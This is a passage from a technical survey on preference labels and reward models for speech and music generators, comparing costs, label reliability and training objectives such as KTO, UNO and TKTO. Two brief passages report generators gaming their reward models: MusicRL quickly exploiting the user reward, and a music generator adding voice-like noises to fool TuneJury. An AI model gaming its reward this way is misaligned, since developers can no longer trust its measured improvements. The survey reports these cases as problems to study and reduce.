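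The reward model avoids that problem because it can judge the new generator's own output. It also spreads the original expense over later projects.

### One label each, or three

SpeechJudge paid for about two and a half judgements per pair. Would the money have gone further with one judgement each on more pairs?

Suppose every listener picks the truly better clip with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority of three listeners is then right with probability

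$$p_3 = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.75$ this gives 84%. The label is better, but it costs three judgements.

To compare the two ways of spending, we can count a vote for the better clip as +1 and a vote for the other as −1. If a listener picks the better clip with probability $p$, the average vote is $p - (1-p) = 2p-1$, which is 1 for a perfect listener and 0 for someone who guesses. This average is the signal in a label, and the variation around it is noise. As in the previous section's A/B tests, half the signal requires about four times as many judgements, so the training value of a label is roughly proportional to $(2p-1)^2$.

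One vote at $p = 0.75$ is worth (2 × 0.75 − 1)², or 0.25, so three votes on three different pairs are worth 0.75 in total. A majority of three votes on one pair is worth (2 × 0.84375 − 1)², or 0.47. Part of the loss comes from treating a 2–1 vote like a 3–0 vote, but giving split votes less weight raises the value only to 0.52.

Calling the third listener only when the first two disagree narrows the gap. At $p = 0.75$, that happens 37.5% of the time, so the rule takes an average of 2.375 judgements per pair for the same 84% accuracy. The same number of judgements on separate pairs would be worth 0.59.

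This result assumes that new pairs are cheap. If producing a pair costs as much as $c$ judgements, the two options break even when

$$\frac{0.25}{1+c} = \frac{0.47}{2.375+c}$$

which gives a $c$ of about 0.54. At 28 cents per judgement, SpeechJudge's rule would be the better buy only if a new pair cost more than about 15 cents to produce. Generating two short clips usually costs far less. Human recordings, or long pieces of music from an expensive model, might cost more.

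The other assumptions are harder to satisfy. Listeners' mistakes may not be independent. If people who learned English later in life all miss the same misplaced stress, neither asking three of them nor adding pairs helps. Errors also need to be symmetric, which they are not if listeners habitually favour the second clip. Pairs differ in difficulty, and even ten listeners may not produce a clear answer on a very close one. Finally, the calculation treats training as a kind of averaging, but a large network that sees the same pairs repeatedly can memorise the wrong labels.

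Agreement rates give a rough estimate of $p$. Two independent listeners agree with probability $a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so $(2p-1)^2 = 2a-1$. SpeechJudge's 61.7% agreement on ordinary English speech implies a $p$ of about 0.74 and a value of 0.23 per vote. For Chinese, 74.4% agreement implies 0.85 and 0.49, so a vote on a Chinese pair was worth about twice as much as one on an English pair. SpeechJudge attributes the lower English agreement mainly to non-native listeners, but also suggests that the English clips may have been closer in quality. If the listeners are the main cause, hiring native speakers could be worth more than hiring more people.

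A related concern is that the hard cases in the reinforcement learning stage probably have a higher share of wrong labels, because they are the pairs where Gemini disagreed with the label. Suppose the majority labels are 84% correct and Gemini's mistakes are unrelated to the listeners'. Given Gemini's 60% agreement with the labels, about a tenth of the 25,000 pairs in the supervised stage would have the wrong label, compared with a quarter of the 17,000 hard cases. Repeated judgements would therefore be most useful on the hard cases.

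Test sets need repeated labels for a different reason. If a fraction $m$ of the test labels are right, a judge with true accuracy $q$ gets a measured score of

$$s = qm + (1-q)(1-m)$$

With one label per pair and $m = 0.75$, a perfect judge scores 75% and one that is right 90% of the time scores 70%. Developers could still rank the two judges given enough pairs, but they could not tell whether a score of 70% meant a poor judge or poor labels. Repeated judgements of each pair make the score easier to interpret and provide the agreement figure needed to estimate $m$. Test sets are small enough to make this affordable, as ten judgements on each of 1,000 pairs would cost about 2,800 dollars at SpeechJudge's price.

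### More ratings on fewer clips: GSRM

Zhang and colleagues did not vary the number of pairs or the level of agreement they required, so their results cannot test this calculation. *GSRM* (Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's reward model for spoken conversations, provides a partial test. It used ratings of single dialogues instead of comparisons. An average of 6.8 people rated each dialogue from 1 to 5 for human-likeness and for qualities such as intonation and pacing. The training set contained 4,579 dialogues of about 49 seconds and about 31,000 sets of ratings.

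GSRM also writes an analysis before it scores, but its training examples came from measurements. Software extracted the pitch, loudness and length of each vowel, and GPT-4o turned these into comments on each sentence. GPT-4o then received the human ratings and wrote an explanation that led to them. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B learned to produce the comments, the explanation and the scores from the audio alone.

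The researchers trained versions on 500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and all 4,579 dialogues, and tested them on 490 conversations from a different speech system. The correlation with average human ratings rose steadily, from about 0.25 with 500 dialogues to 0.465 with the full set, and had not levelled off.

This supports only part of the argument for quantity, because every version used the same number of raters per dialogue, so the larger sets also cost proportionally more. A full test would hold the total number of ratings fixed, for example by comparing one rating on each of 4,579 dialogues with an average of 6.8 ratings on each of about 670.

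Reinforcement learning did not make up for a lack of supervised examples. When the researchers used 500 dialogues for supervised training and the other 4,079 only to reward accurate scores, the correlation was only 0.270. With another reward formula, the model learned to give almost every clip the same safe score, and the correlation fell to 0.012. SpeechJudge, by contrast, trained on 25,000 supervised examples before reinforcement learning.

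Shen and colleagues describe GSRM as close to human consistency. They split the raters of each dialogue into two halves, correlated the halves' average ratings, and got 0.533 for dialogues from the training system and 0.532 for the others. They treat these figures as an upper limit for any automatic judge, but the limit is higher because half a panel is noisier than the full panel they measured GSRM against. The previous section's formula for averaging listeners gives the full panel a reliability of 0.70 when its halves correlate at 0.533. A perfect judge of the raters' shared opinion would correlate with that panel at the square root of 0.70, or about 0.83.

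By the same reasoning, a single additional listener would reach about 0.42. GSRM scored 0.401 on dialogues from the training system, so it is roughly as good as one listener, which is still useful for a judge that can score thousands of clips.

Using GSRM as the reward in GRPO improved one of Meta's speech models. The researchers trained it on 9,200 spoken prompts, with four replies to each. Five people then compared the old and new models on each of 50 test prompts. The new model won on naturalness for 82% of the prompts and lost for 12%.

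### Checking machine labels: UniSRM

UniSRM needed far fewer human judgements because people only checked machine-generated labels. For its basic comparison task, Wang and colleagues used Gemini-2.0-Flash to score both clips for wording, similarity to the target speaker, expressiveness and naturalness, and labelled the clip with the higher total as better. They trained on 11,146 of these labels without human checks.

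People checked only the pairs meant for reinforcement learning and testing. Three listeners judged each pair at 1.05 RMB per judgement, and the researchers kept a pair only if a majority agreed with Gemini. This left 2,787 pairs for reinforcement learning and 498 for testing. Checking those pairs cost about 10,300 RMB, or $1,450 at SpeechJudge's exchange rate. The total cost was higher because listeners also judged the pairs that the researchers discarded.

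The reinforcement learning stage added a reward for consistent reasoning. UniSRM scores the same four qualities before choosing a winner, and the reward was higher when its scores ranked the clips on each quality in the same order as Gemini's. Accuracy on the test pairs was 60.2% after the supervised stage, 60.4% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format and the final verdict, and 65.1% with the extra reward. The extra reward therefore added about 23 correct pairs out of 498. The listeners had confirmed only the overall winner, so this reward trained UniSRM to match rankings on each quality that came from Gemini alone.

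| Judge | What people did | Amount of human input | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechJudge | Compared two clips, two or three people per pair | 99,000 pairs, 42,000 used for training | 77.2% of unanimous pairs |
| GSRM | Rated single dialogues, 6.8 people on average | 4,579 training dialogues | Correlation of 0.401 on the training system's speech, 0.465 on another's |
| UniSRM | Checked Gemini's verdicts, three people per pair | 3,285 confirmed pairs | 65.1% of pairs on which people and Gemini agreed |

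These scores can't be used to rank the three judges because each comes from a different test. Wang and colleagues ran SpeechJudge's model on their own pairs, and it reached only 57.2%. But those pairs were in English, the model's weaker language, and the listeners judged wording and speaker similarity as well as naturalness. UniSRM's test also leaves out every pair on which listeners overruled Gemini-2.0-Flash, so it cannot show whether UniSRM learned Gemini's mistakes.

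UniSRM scored between 86% and 91% on harder-sounding tasks, such as choosing a reply that fits a spoken conversation. But the researchers had created many of the wrong replies by changing the words, and using WER alone scored 84% on the conversation task. SOMOS, a collection of human ratings that UniSRM had not seen, is a better check. On the cleaner version of SOMOS, UniSRM's correlation with the ratings was 0.261, barely above Gemini-2.5-Flash's 0.250. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) includes UniSRM among the judges it examines for acoustic shortcuts.

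Large purchases of human labels have continued. In *M5-TTS*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer called VoiceJudge on about 100,000 human-judged pairs to compare TTS systems without a new listening test each time. It rated their system higher than a competitor in 84.9% of 311 pairs, and in 86.5% when they swapped the order of the clips. The same system won in both orders for 92.6% of pairs, so the scorer is fairly consistent, though it could still be wrong. The researchers describe its agreement with people as good but give no figure, so readers cannot tell how many listeners would agree with its ratings.

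## User feedback and a small labelled set: MusicRL and BATON

SpeechJudge paid professionals for every judgement. Two systems from 2024 had already used cheaper sources of human labels. Google DeepMind's MusicRL used votes from people trying out a music generator. BATON, from Tsinghua University and Huawei, had people check a few thousand sound effects and then trained a model to label more.

### Votes from people using a music generator

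*MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) started with MusicLM, a language model that turns a text description into music tokens. Google offered MusicLM to the public on its AI Test Kitchen website. Users typed a description, received two 20-second clips, and could give a trophy to the one they preferred. The site didn't tell them how to choose, because the researchers wanted to capture overall taste. The researchers kept only votes from users who had listened to both clips, which left 300,000 pairs.

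If those users played both clips to the end, they spent over 3,300 hours listening. Paying them the 12 dollars an hour assumed in the first section would have cost 40,000 dollars. Google still paid to run the website and generate the clips.

MusicRL trained a reward model on 285,000 of the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula and kept 15,000 for testing. The model started as a copy of MusicLM, because one trained from scratch did no better than chance. It predicted the user's choice in 60% of the test pairs.

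Users' choices are hard to predict. When the researchers judged 156 of the pairs, they also agreed with the user 60% of the time. If the researchers and users were equally reliable, the previous section's agreement formula implies that each picked the better clip about 72% of the time. A perfect judge of shared taste would then match about 72% of the votes, so the reward model probably had room to improve. But with only 156 pairs, that maximum could be from about 60% to 80%.

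By the same formula, each MusicRL vote has a training value of 0.2, compared with 0.23 for SpeechJudge's English votes and 0.49 for its Chinese votes. MusicRL made up for its weak labels by using a very large number of them.

### User votes against automatic rewards

Cideron and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three versions of MusicLM. MusicRL-R used two automatic rewards, one from MuLan, a network that measures how well music fits a description, and one from a MOS predictor for sound quality. The predictor was trained on human ratings, three per clip, so MusicRL-R still depended on some human labels. MusicRL-U used the reward model trained on user votes. To make MusicRL-RU, they briefly trained MusicRL-R further on the user reward.

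Experienced music listeners compared the versions on 101 prompts, with three people judging each pair of clips. Leaving out ties, they preferred MusicRL-R to the original model 83% of the time, MusicRL-U 74%, and MusicRL-RU 87%. MusicRL-RU also beat MusicRL-R 66% of the time and MusicRL-U 62%. Ties were common. MusicRL-R's 83% comes from 65% wins, 22% ties and 13% losses.

The 66% is the best evidence that the user votes were worth collecting, because it measures what they added to a model that already had the automatic rewards. Used alone, the votes and the automatic rewards each produced a model with an average rating of 3.54, against 3.07 for the original model and 3.82 for the combination. The test may have favoured MusicRL-R, though, because listeners were asked to consider sound quality and fit to the description as well as overall appeal, and MusicRL-R had trained on measures of the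 first two.

Training on the automatic rewards before the user reward worked better than training on all three at once. The researchers suspect this is because the generator began to exploit the user reward in under 2,000 steps, while the other rewards took about 10,000 steps to optimise. When they trained on the user reward for too long, the music matched its description much less closely.

### What the votes captured, and what they cost

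MusicRL tested whether simpler measures could explain the users' choices. Users preferred the clip with the higher MuLan score only 51.6% of the time, and the clip with the higher quality score 53.3% of the time. Removing the description from the reward model's input barely changed its accuracy, while cutting the audio to 3–5 seconds reduced accuracy from 60% to 56%. A few seconds should be enough to judge sound quality, so users probably also responded to features that take longer to hear. The experiment didn't identify those features, which could include how a melody develops.

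It also doesn't show that users ignored their own descriptions. Both clips came from the same model and prompt, so they may often have fitted the prompt about equally well. MuLan may also have missed differences that users noticed.

Cideron and colleagues argue that users represent a product's audience better than hired raters, who may live elsewhere and have different reasons for taking part. But these users had chosen to try an experimental website, and only some of them awarded trophies. Hired raters evaluated the trained models, so the study doesn't show whether users liked the new music more. The users had also voted on music from a different version of MusicLM than the one the researchers trained.

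Only a company with a popular generator can collect labels this way, and the MusicRL votes were still private in late 2025, as Herremans and Roy note in *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025).

### BATON: labelling some clips and predicting the rest

BATON addressed a narrower problem: sound-effect generators often leave out a sound or put sounds in the wrong order. A listener can usually answer yes or no after hearing one clip, so no comparison is necessary. Liao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *BATON*, worked in three stages:

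1. **Collecting labels.** GPT-4 wrote captions that combined two or three common sounds, such as a baby crying while waves crash. TANGO, a diffusion model, generated five 10-second clips for each of 962 captions, or 4,810 clips in total. People labelled 2,763 of them. They checked 1,431 clips for the presence of two sounds, and 1,332 for three sounds in the right order. They could skip unclear clips.
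2. **Training a reward model.** The researchers passed each caption and clip through CLAP, a pair of networks that place text and sound in a shared space. A small network on top learned to predict the human label as a score between 0 and 1. It then scored clips that nobody had labelled.
3. **Training the generator.** TANGO trained on its own clips, with each clip's influence depending on its reward.

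Playing every labelled clip once takes less than eight hours. The loss in the third stage is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{data}}}\big[r(c,x)\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is clip $x$ with noise added at step $t$, $c$ is the caption, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the generator's estimate of that noise. The squared difference is the ordinary diffusion loss, and $r(c,x)$ is the reward. A clip with a reward of 1 counts as a normal training example, and a clip with a reward of 0 has no effect. Unlike DPO, this loss doesn't push the generator away from low-reward clips. The second term adds about 2,500 examples from TANGO's original training data, with a weight $\beta$ of 0.5, to keep the generator from changing too much.

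Forty listeners, in two groups, confirmed the improvement. On a five-point scale, their ratings for fit to the caption rose from 3.70 to 4.42 for captions with two sounds and from 3.83 to 4.41 for captions with three. Ratings for sound quality rose by about half a point in both groups.

### What the machine labels added

Liao and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the data missing and measured the CLAP score on the three-sound task. This score measures the similarity between caption and audio. They sometimes call it "accuracy", but 41.9% doesn't mean that 41.9% of the clips were right.

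| Training | CLAP score |
|---|---|
| Original TANGO | 35.9% |
| All clips, ignoring the labels | 37.5% |
| Human labels only | 38.8% |
| Machine labels only | 38.8% |
| Human and machine labels | 41.9% |

Adding machine labels to the human ones raised the score by 3.1 points. It also roughly doubled the number of generated clips, and the experiment didn't test twice as many human labels, so some of the gain may come from the extra clips. Training on all the clips without any labels added 1.6 points (second row), which suggests that this effect is real but limited.

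The metric is a bigger concern. The reward model used CLAP's networks, so a CLAP score may favour versions trained on the reward model's labels. Listeners rated the final system but not the version trained only on human labels, so their ratings can't be used to determine how much the machine labels helped.

### How mistakes spread

When a model trained on a small labelled set scores new clips, it can reduce the effect of some human mistakes and spread others. If one annotator misses a sound through inattention, correct labels on similar clips can outweigh the error. If the annotators all accept clips in which the second sound is barely audible, the model learns to accept such clips too. Gaps in the labelled set can also mislead the model. BATON drew on 200 types of sound, and each appeared in only about 34 labelled clips on average.

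The harm also depends on how often the generator fails, so the same error rate does more damage on harder tasks, where the generator most needs improvement. Suppose the reward model correctly judges 85% of good clips and 85% of bad clips. Among two-sound clips with a clear human label, 66% were good, so about 8% of the clips the model accepted would be bad. Only 39% of the three-sound clips were good, so that share would rise to 22%.

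Liao and colleagues don't report the reward model's accuracy. They had it score 240 test clips that two people had annotated, and they present the clustering of its scores near 0 and 1 as a sign that it matched human ratings. But clustering only shows that the model was confident, and its scores could still be wrong. Annotators had also skipped 15.5% of the two-sound clips, so the model had no labels for them but still had to score similar clips. Comparing its scores with human labels kept out of training would have measured its accuracy. A later section describes how SpeechCritic uses a few hundred human comparisons to calibrate a machine labeller.

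### Public preference data for music

Developers no longer need a product like Google's to obtain music preferences. Grötschla, Solak and colleagues released about 15,000 comparisons by 2,500 people, covering music from 12 generators, in *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025). *Music Arena* (2025) describes a website where visitors compare generators and the organisers regularly publish the votes. For *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), a test of music reward models, researchers kept only 1,340 of the 2,800 Music Arena records they processed, after removing failed generations, ties and votes that both clips were bad.

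*TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combined these two sources with two other public datasets to get about 22,000 pairs, some built from professional musicians' ratings. A small reward model trained on 17,554 of the pairs chose the preferred clip in 70.9% of test pairs.

This doesn't make TuneJury better than MusicRL's reward model, which reached 60%. Most of TuneJury's pairs contain clips from different generators, while MusicRL's users compared two clips from the same generator. Training a generator on its own samples requires the second kind of comparison, which is probably harder.

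TuneJury also became less accurate on newer music. Its agreement with Music Arena votes fell to about 54% for February and March 2026 and 64% for April, partly because the votes were noisy. Kim and colleagues found that about 100 new votes were enough to correct the scores of new generators and recover about five percentage points of agreement. An old preference dataset may therefore need only a small update to stay useful.

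CMI-RewardBench's own reward model uses human and machine labels in a different order from BATON. It trains first on about 110,000 labels from a language model, then on about 6,600 human-labelled pairs. Kim and colleagues report that its correlation with human ratings of musicality on one test was 0.83, against 0.50 for a version without the machine labels. Training on human labels last may correct some of the errors learned from the machine labels.

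### Which recent gains listeners confirmed

*Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* describes a generator trained with TuneJury scores. The researchers attached a score to each of about 535,000 training clips so that the generator could learn what high-scoring music sounds like. The generator then made about 630 clips, and the researchers added the best 64, chosen by a mix of TuneJury and CLAP scores, to its training data. This raised its average TuneJury score from 0.03 to 0.52. A final round of DPO (covered in a later section) on 2,000 CLAP-ranked pairs made no measurable difference.

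The researchers did not test these gains with listeners, and the TuneJury score is weak evidence because they had also used it to choose the training clips. Earlier, when TuneJury scored complete recordings, including any singing, the generator learned to exploit it by adding voice-like noises to instrumental music. Scoring only the instrumental part reduced the problem.

Listeners did test *MR-FLOWDPO* (Ziv, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which applied DPO to 90,000 pairs without collecting new human labels. Automatic measures scored each clip for fit to the description, production quality and musical consistency. The preferred clip in each pair had to score higher on all three, and by a large margin on at least one. This rule addresses a conflict that *DiffRhythm 2* (2025) reports, in which training song generators for more accurate lyrics often made songs less musical.

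Five people judged each of 100 pairs of clips. Across all the judgements, the smaller of two trained models beat its starting version by 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of 12. The larger model beat its own starting version by 17 points, with a margin of 10. The smaller model had better sound quality than MusicGen, an older generator, but no clear overall lead over it.

The smaller model's Fréchet audio distance, which compares a set of generated clips with real recordings, also worsened from 2.70 to 6.47 after training, even though listeners preferred the new music. The TuneJury-trained generator improved on a version of the same metric, but that improvement can't replace a listening test.

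Some developers still pay for expert labels. In the *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026), music experts ranked groups of four clips made from the same instructions and lyrics. The developers kept only the pair with the largest difference in each group, which gave about 2,000 pairs from 8,000 clips. This method makes the labels clearer but needs twice as many clips as ordinary comparisons.

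## Labels without matched pairs: UNO, TKTO and FPO

DPO learns only from two clips made from the same input, one better than the other. When listeners mark single clips as good or bad, as BATON's annotators did, many of those marks never find a partner. Suppose a fraction $p$ of a generator's clips is good, and its clips for one input succeed or fail independently. Two clips for the same input then get opposite marks with probability

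$$2p(1-p)$$

This is 42% at $p = 0.7$ and 9.5% at $p = 0.95$. If listeners mark two clips for each of 1,000 inputs, DPO gets 420 usable pairs from the weaker generator and 95 from the better one. With the better generator, the other 1,810 marks go unused, and each usable pair takes about 21 listens, compared with about 5 for the weaker one.

Real yields can be much lower, because clips of the same text tend to succeed or fail together. In *Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization for LLM-based Text-to-Speech*, Kotoge and Sasaki (2026) generated five clips of each of several thousand Japanese sentences containing a word with two pronunciations. Their model pronounced the word correctly about 68% of the time. If the clips had been independent, about 85% of the sentences would have had both a correct and an incorrect one, but only 10.5% gave both a good and a bad clip.

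Asking listeners to compare two clips directly wastes less data, because they can prefer one even when both are good. But SpeechJudge discarded about 20,000 of its 99,000 pairs as ties. The alternative is a training method that can use every marked clip on its own.

### How KTO learns from one clip at a time

Most speech methods that learn from unpaired labels build on Kahneman-Tversky optimization (*KTO*; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which was developed for text. KTO borrows from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value uncertain outcomes such as gambles. In that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. Each further unit of gain or loss matters less, and a typical person feels a loss about 2.25 times as strongly as an equal gain.

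To apply this to a generator, KTO needs a measure of gain. It uses the log-ratio $m_\theta(x,y)$ from the DPO loss, which is positive when training has made a clip more probable and negative when it has made it less so. For the best generator under the penalised objective in the first section, this log-ratio equals $r(x,y)/\beta-\log Z(x)$. In a pair, the unknown $Z(x)$ cancels. With a single clip there is nothing to cancel it, so KTO subtracts a reference point, the average log-ratio over the generator's own outputs:

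$$z_0(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[m_\theta(x,y')\big]=\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\big]$$

For the best generator $\pi^*$, this average also contains $-\log Z(x)$, so the subtraction removes it:

$$m^*(x,y)-z_0(x)=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*}\big[r(x,y')\big]\Big)$$

What remains is how much better the clip is than the generator's average clip for the same input.

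KTO then converts gains and losses into a value with the logistic function $\sigma$, treating good and bad clips separately:

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if the clip is good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0-m_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if the clip is bad}\end{cases}$$

Training minimises the average of $\lambda_y-v(x,y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for a good clip and $\lambda_U$ for a bad one. This pushes the log-ratio of good clips above the reference point $z_0$ and that of bad clips below it. If the generator crudely makes all the good clips more probable, $z_0$ also rises, which cancels the gain.

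KTO estimates $z_0$ because computing it exactly would mean sampling new outputs at every step. It matches each input in a small batch with another input's output, averages the log-ratios, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. In practice, KTO therefore compares every clip in the batch with the same estimate rather than with the average for that clip's own input.

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the total weight of the good examples be between 1 and 1.5 times that of the bad ones. With 1,900 good clips and 100 bad ones, each bad clip should then count 13 to 19 times as much as a good one. Wrongly marking a clip as bad therefore does far more damage than wrongly marking one as good. The logistic curve gives KTO some protection against such mistakes because it is flat at both ends.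 If a mark strongly contradicts the reward implied by the generator, that clip has little influence on training. The same flatness can also remove the influence of correct marks on clips that are hard to learn from.

The best evidence that KTO doesn't depend on pairs comes from a test on text. Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one output per input, which cut the data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 65% for KTO on all the data and 60% for DPO. The margins of error are nearly four points, so KTO with one output per input did about as well as DPO. However, the researchers made the labels by splitting a dataset of comparisons into good and bad outputs.

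Scoring good and bad outputs separately may also make training more stable. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* compared four objectives on the TTS model CosyVoice. When the experimenters lowered $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01, DPO's word error rate rose from 4.6% to 29.8%. Two objectives that score the preferred and rejected clips separately stayed between 3.7% and 3.8%, slightly better than the model's 3.9% before this training. The test was small, with two values of $\beta$ on one model, and did not include KTO.

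### UNO: weighting labels by uncertainty

In *Enhancing Zero-shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis with Human Feedback*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) adapted KTO to speech. They argue that a zero-shot TTS model given the same text and voice sample produces clips too similar for listeners to rank. They therefore combined each text with several voice samples, which gave more varied clips but ruled out DPO because the inputs no longer matched.

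Their method, uncertainty-aware optimization (UNO), also takes into account how much annotators disagree about each clip. For text $t$, voice sample $p$, clip $s$ and uncertainty $u$, the value function is

$$V_{\text{TTS}}(t,p,s;u)=\begin{cases}\sigma\big(u^{-1}\cdot R(t,p,s)-Z_{\text{ref}}\big) & \text{if }(t,p,s;u)\sim\mathcal{P}_{\text{pos}}\\[2pt] \sigma\big(Z_{\text{ref}}-u^{-1}\cdot R(t,p,s)\big) & \text{if }(t,p,s;u)\sim\mathcal{P}_{\text{neg}}\end{cases}$$

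$R$ is the same log-ratio as before, $Z_{\text{ref}}$ is KTO's reference point, and $\mathcal{P}_{\text{pos}}$ and $\mathcal{P}_{\text{neg}}$ are the pools of good and bad clips. Training minimises the average of $1-V_{\text{TTS}}$. The main change from KTO is that $1/u$ replaces the fixed $\beta$.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose all three listeners approve of one clip, which gets $u = 0.1$, and two of three approve of another, which gets $u = 0.5$. For simplicity, let $Z_{\text{ref}}$ be zero and use the raw values of $1/u$, which Chen and colleagues normalise. The push towards making a good clip more probable is the slope of its value, $\sigma(1-\sigma)/u$:

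| Log-ratio R | Clip's probability relative to the start | Push when all three approve | Push when two approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 times | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.22 times | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 times | 0.07 | 0.39 |

At the start of training, the disputed clip's update is a fifth the size of the unanimous clip's. Later the disputed clip gets the larger update, because the unanimous clip reaches the flat part of the curve sooner. Chen and colleagues say that low uncertainty allows more aggressive updates, but this is true only early in training. They trained for a single pass over the data, so the early updates probably mattered most.

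#### What UNO was trained on

Despite the paper's title, the labels in the main experiments came from two neural networks that simulated human annotators. These simulators had learned from SOMOS, which contains more than 20,000 synthetic clips with an average of 17.9 human ratings each. Chen and colleagues generated 400 new clips with VoiceCraft, a TTS language model, and the simulators predicted an average rating and a variance for each one. The average determined whether the clip was labelled good or bad, and the variance was used as the uncertainty. UNO therefore saved money by reusing about 360,000 ratings that people had already given. A later version, *Improving Zero-shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis with AI Feedback* (2025), presents the method as learning from neural networks, including the TTS model itself.

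Training on 200 good and 200 bad clips took about ten minutes on one graphics processor. The baselines included two based on SpeechAlign, one using DPO and one using a variant of it, and a version of PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. MOSNet, a MOS predictor that had no part in UNO's labelling, scored the results:

| Model | WER | Speaker similarity | Predicted MOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceCraft | 8.4% | 0.84 | 3.65 |
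| PPO | 7.7% | 0.88 | 3.85 |
| SpeechAlign with DPO | 7.2% | 0.91 | 3.86 |
| SpeechAlign with the DPO variant | 6.9% | 0.90 | 3.90 |
| UNO, better simulator on MOS | 2.6% | 0.91 | 4.31 |
| Human recordings | 2.0% | – | 4.52 |

This doesn't prove that unpaired labels work better than pairs, because the training data differed as well as the loss. The SpeechAlign versions were trained with human recordings as the preferred clips.

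Ten listeners then rated 120 clips. The average rating was 3.38 for VoiceCraft, 4.06 for UNO and 4.55 for human recordings. Chen and colleagues nevertheless say that UNO sounded as good as the recordings, based on a separate A/B test. That test had only 120 judgements, too few to reliably detect a win rate below about 63%. The half-point gap in the ratings is better evidence, and it suggests that listeners could still tell UNO from the recordings.

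Listeners reported that the repetitions and interruptions in VoiceCraft's speech had disappeared, leaving smaller errors such as mispronounced or missing words. Much of the improvement therefore came from removing obvious failures. UNO also helped a larger VoiceCraft model, which had less room to improve, raising its predicted MOS from 4.30 to 4.41 and lowering its WER from 2.7% to 2.2%.

#### How much the uncertainty and the listeners mattered

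The uncertainty term contributed little to quality. Predicted MOS was 4.24 with the same uncertainty value for every clip and 4.31 with individual values. The full version reduced predicted disagreement between raters, but that prediction came from one of the simulators that had labelled the training data.

Using 10,000 clips instead of 400 also helped little, raising predicted MOS only to 4.40. The balance of good and bad clips mattered more. With 50 good and 200 bad clips, predicted MOS was 4.20, but with 200 good and 50 bad it was 4.01. A good generator seldom produces bad clips, so a developer may have to listen to many clips to collect enough bad ones.

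Chen and colleagues also ran one version with real annotators. Three listeners heard the clips in batches of four and tried to choose two good and two bad ones from each. Clips on which all three agreed got an uncertainty of 0.1, and the rest got 0.5. The trained model got a MOS of 3.98, close to the 4.06 from training on the simulators' labels, but the same three listeners gave both the labels and the final ratings, so the result shows that UNO can learn what those three people like. At the first section's 10 cents per judgement, their 1,200 labels would have cost 120 dollars.

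### TKTO: finding the tokens that matter

If a model misreads one word, KTO lowers the probability of the entire clip, including the words the model read correctly, because the label applies to the whole clip and doesn't show where the fault is. Kotoge and Sasaki addressed this with token-level KTO (TKTO), which finds the important tokens without anyone marking them.

Their test case was the Japanese word 辛い, which means "spicy" when pronounced *karai* and "hard" when pronounced *tsurai*. Readers can tell which is right only from context. GPT-5 wrote 5,000 sentences, half for each reading, and a TTS model spoke every sentence five times in each of two voices. From each set of five, the researchers chose a clip with the correct reading and the lowest character error rate as the good example, and one with the wrong reading and the highest error rate as the bad example. A speech recogniser measured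 the error rates, and the paper describes no human labelling at this stage.

TKTO then works in two steps:

1. The researchers train two copies of the generator with KTO. One copy, $\pi^+$, learns from the correct labels, and the other, $\pi^-$, learns from the same clips with every label reversed. On most tokens the two give similar probabilities. They differ most where the choice of token separates good clips from bad ones. Each token $y_t$ gets the weight

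$$w_t=e^{\mu d_t},\qquad d_t=\min\big(2,\;\max(-2,\;\log p_t^+-\log p_t^-)\big)$$

2. They train the final generator with the KTO value function applied to each token separately and multiplied by its weight.

Here $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities that $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ assign to the token given everything before it, and $\mu$ is 1 in good clips and −1 in bad ones. Limiting the log-ratio to between −2 and 2 keeps the weights between about 0.14 and 7.4. Training the two extra models took about ten minutes on eight GPUs.

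According to its abstract, TKTO gives targeted tokens 12.8 times stronger rewards. That figure compares average log-ratios, which were −1.54 for the ambiguous word in bad clips and 0.12 for tokens overall. Taking the exponential of 1.54 gives the word a weight of about 4.7 in bad clips, compared with about 1.2 in good clips, where its average log-ratio was 0.22. TKTO therefore mostly emphasises the mistakes.

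| Training | Labels | Correct reading (female / male voice) | CER (female / male voice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.3% / 66.8% | 12.8% / 13.8% |
| DPO | Paired | 70.6% / 69.3% | 12.0% / 13.0% |
| KTO | Paired | 65.4% / 65.1% | 6.6% / 7.4% |
| KTO | Unpaired | 93.3% / 95.2% | 7.9% / 8.7% |
| TKTO | Paired | 68.1% / 70.1% | 5.9% / 6.6% |
| TKTO | Unpaired | 94.9% / 95.8% | 7.5% / 8.5% |

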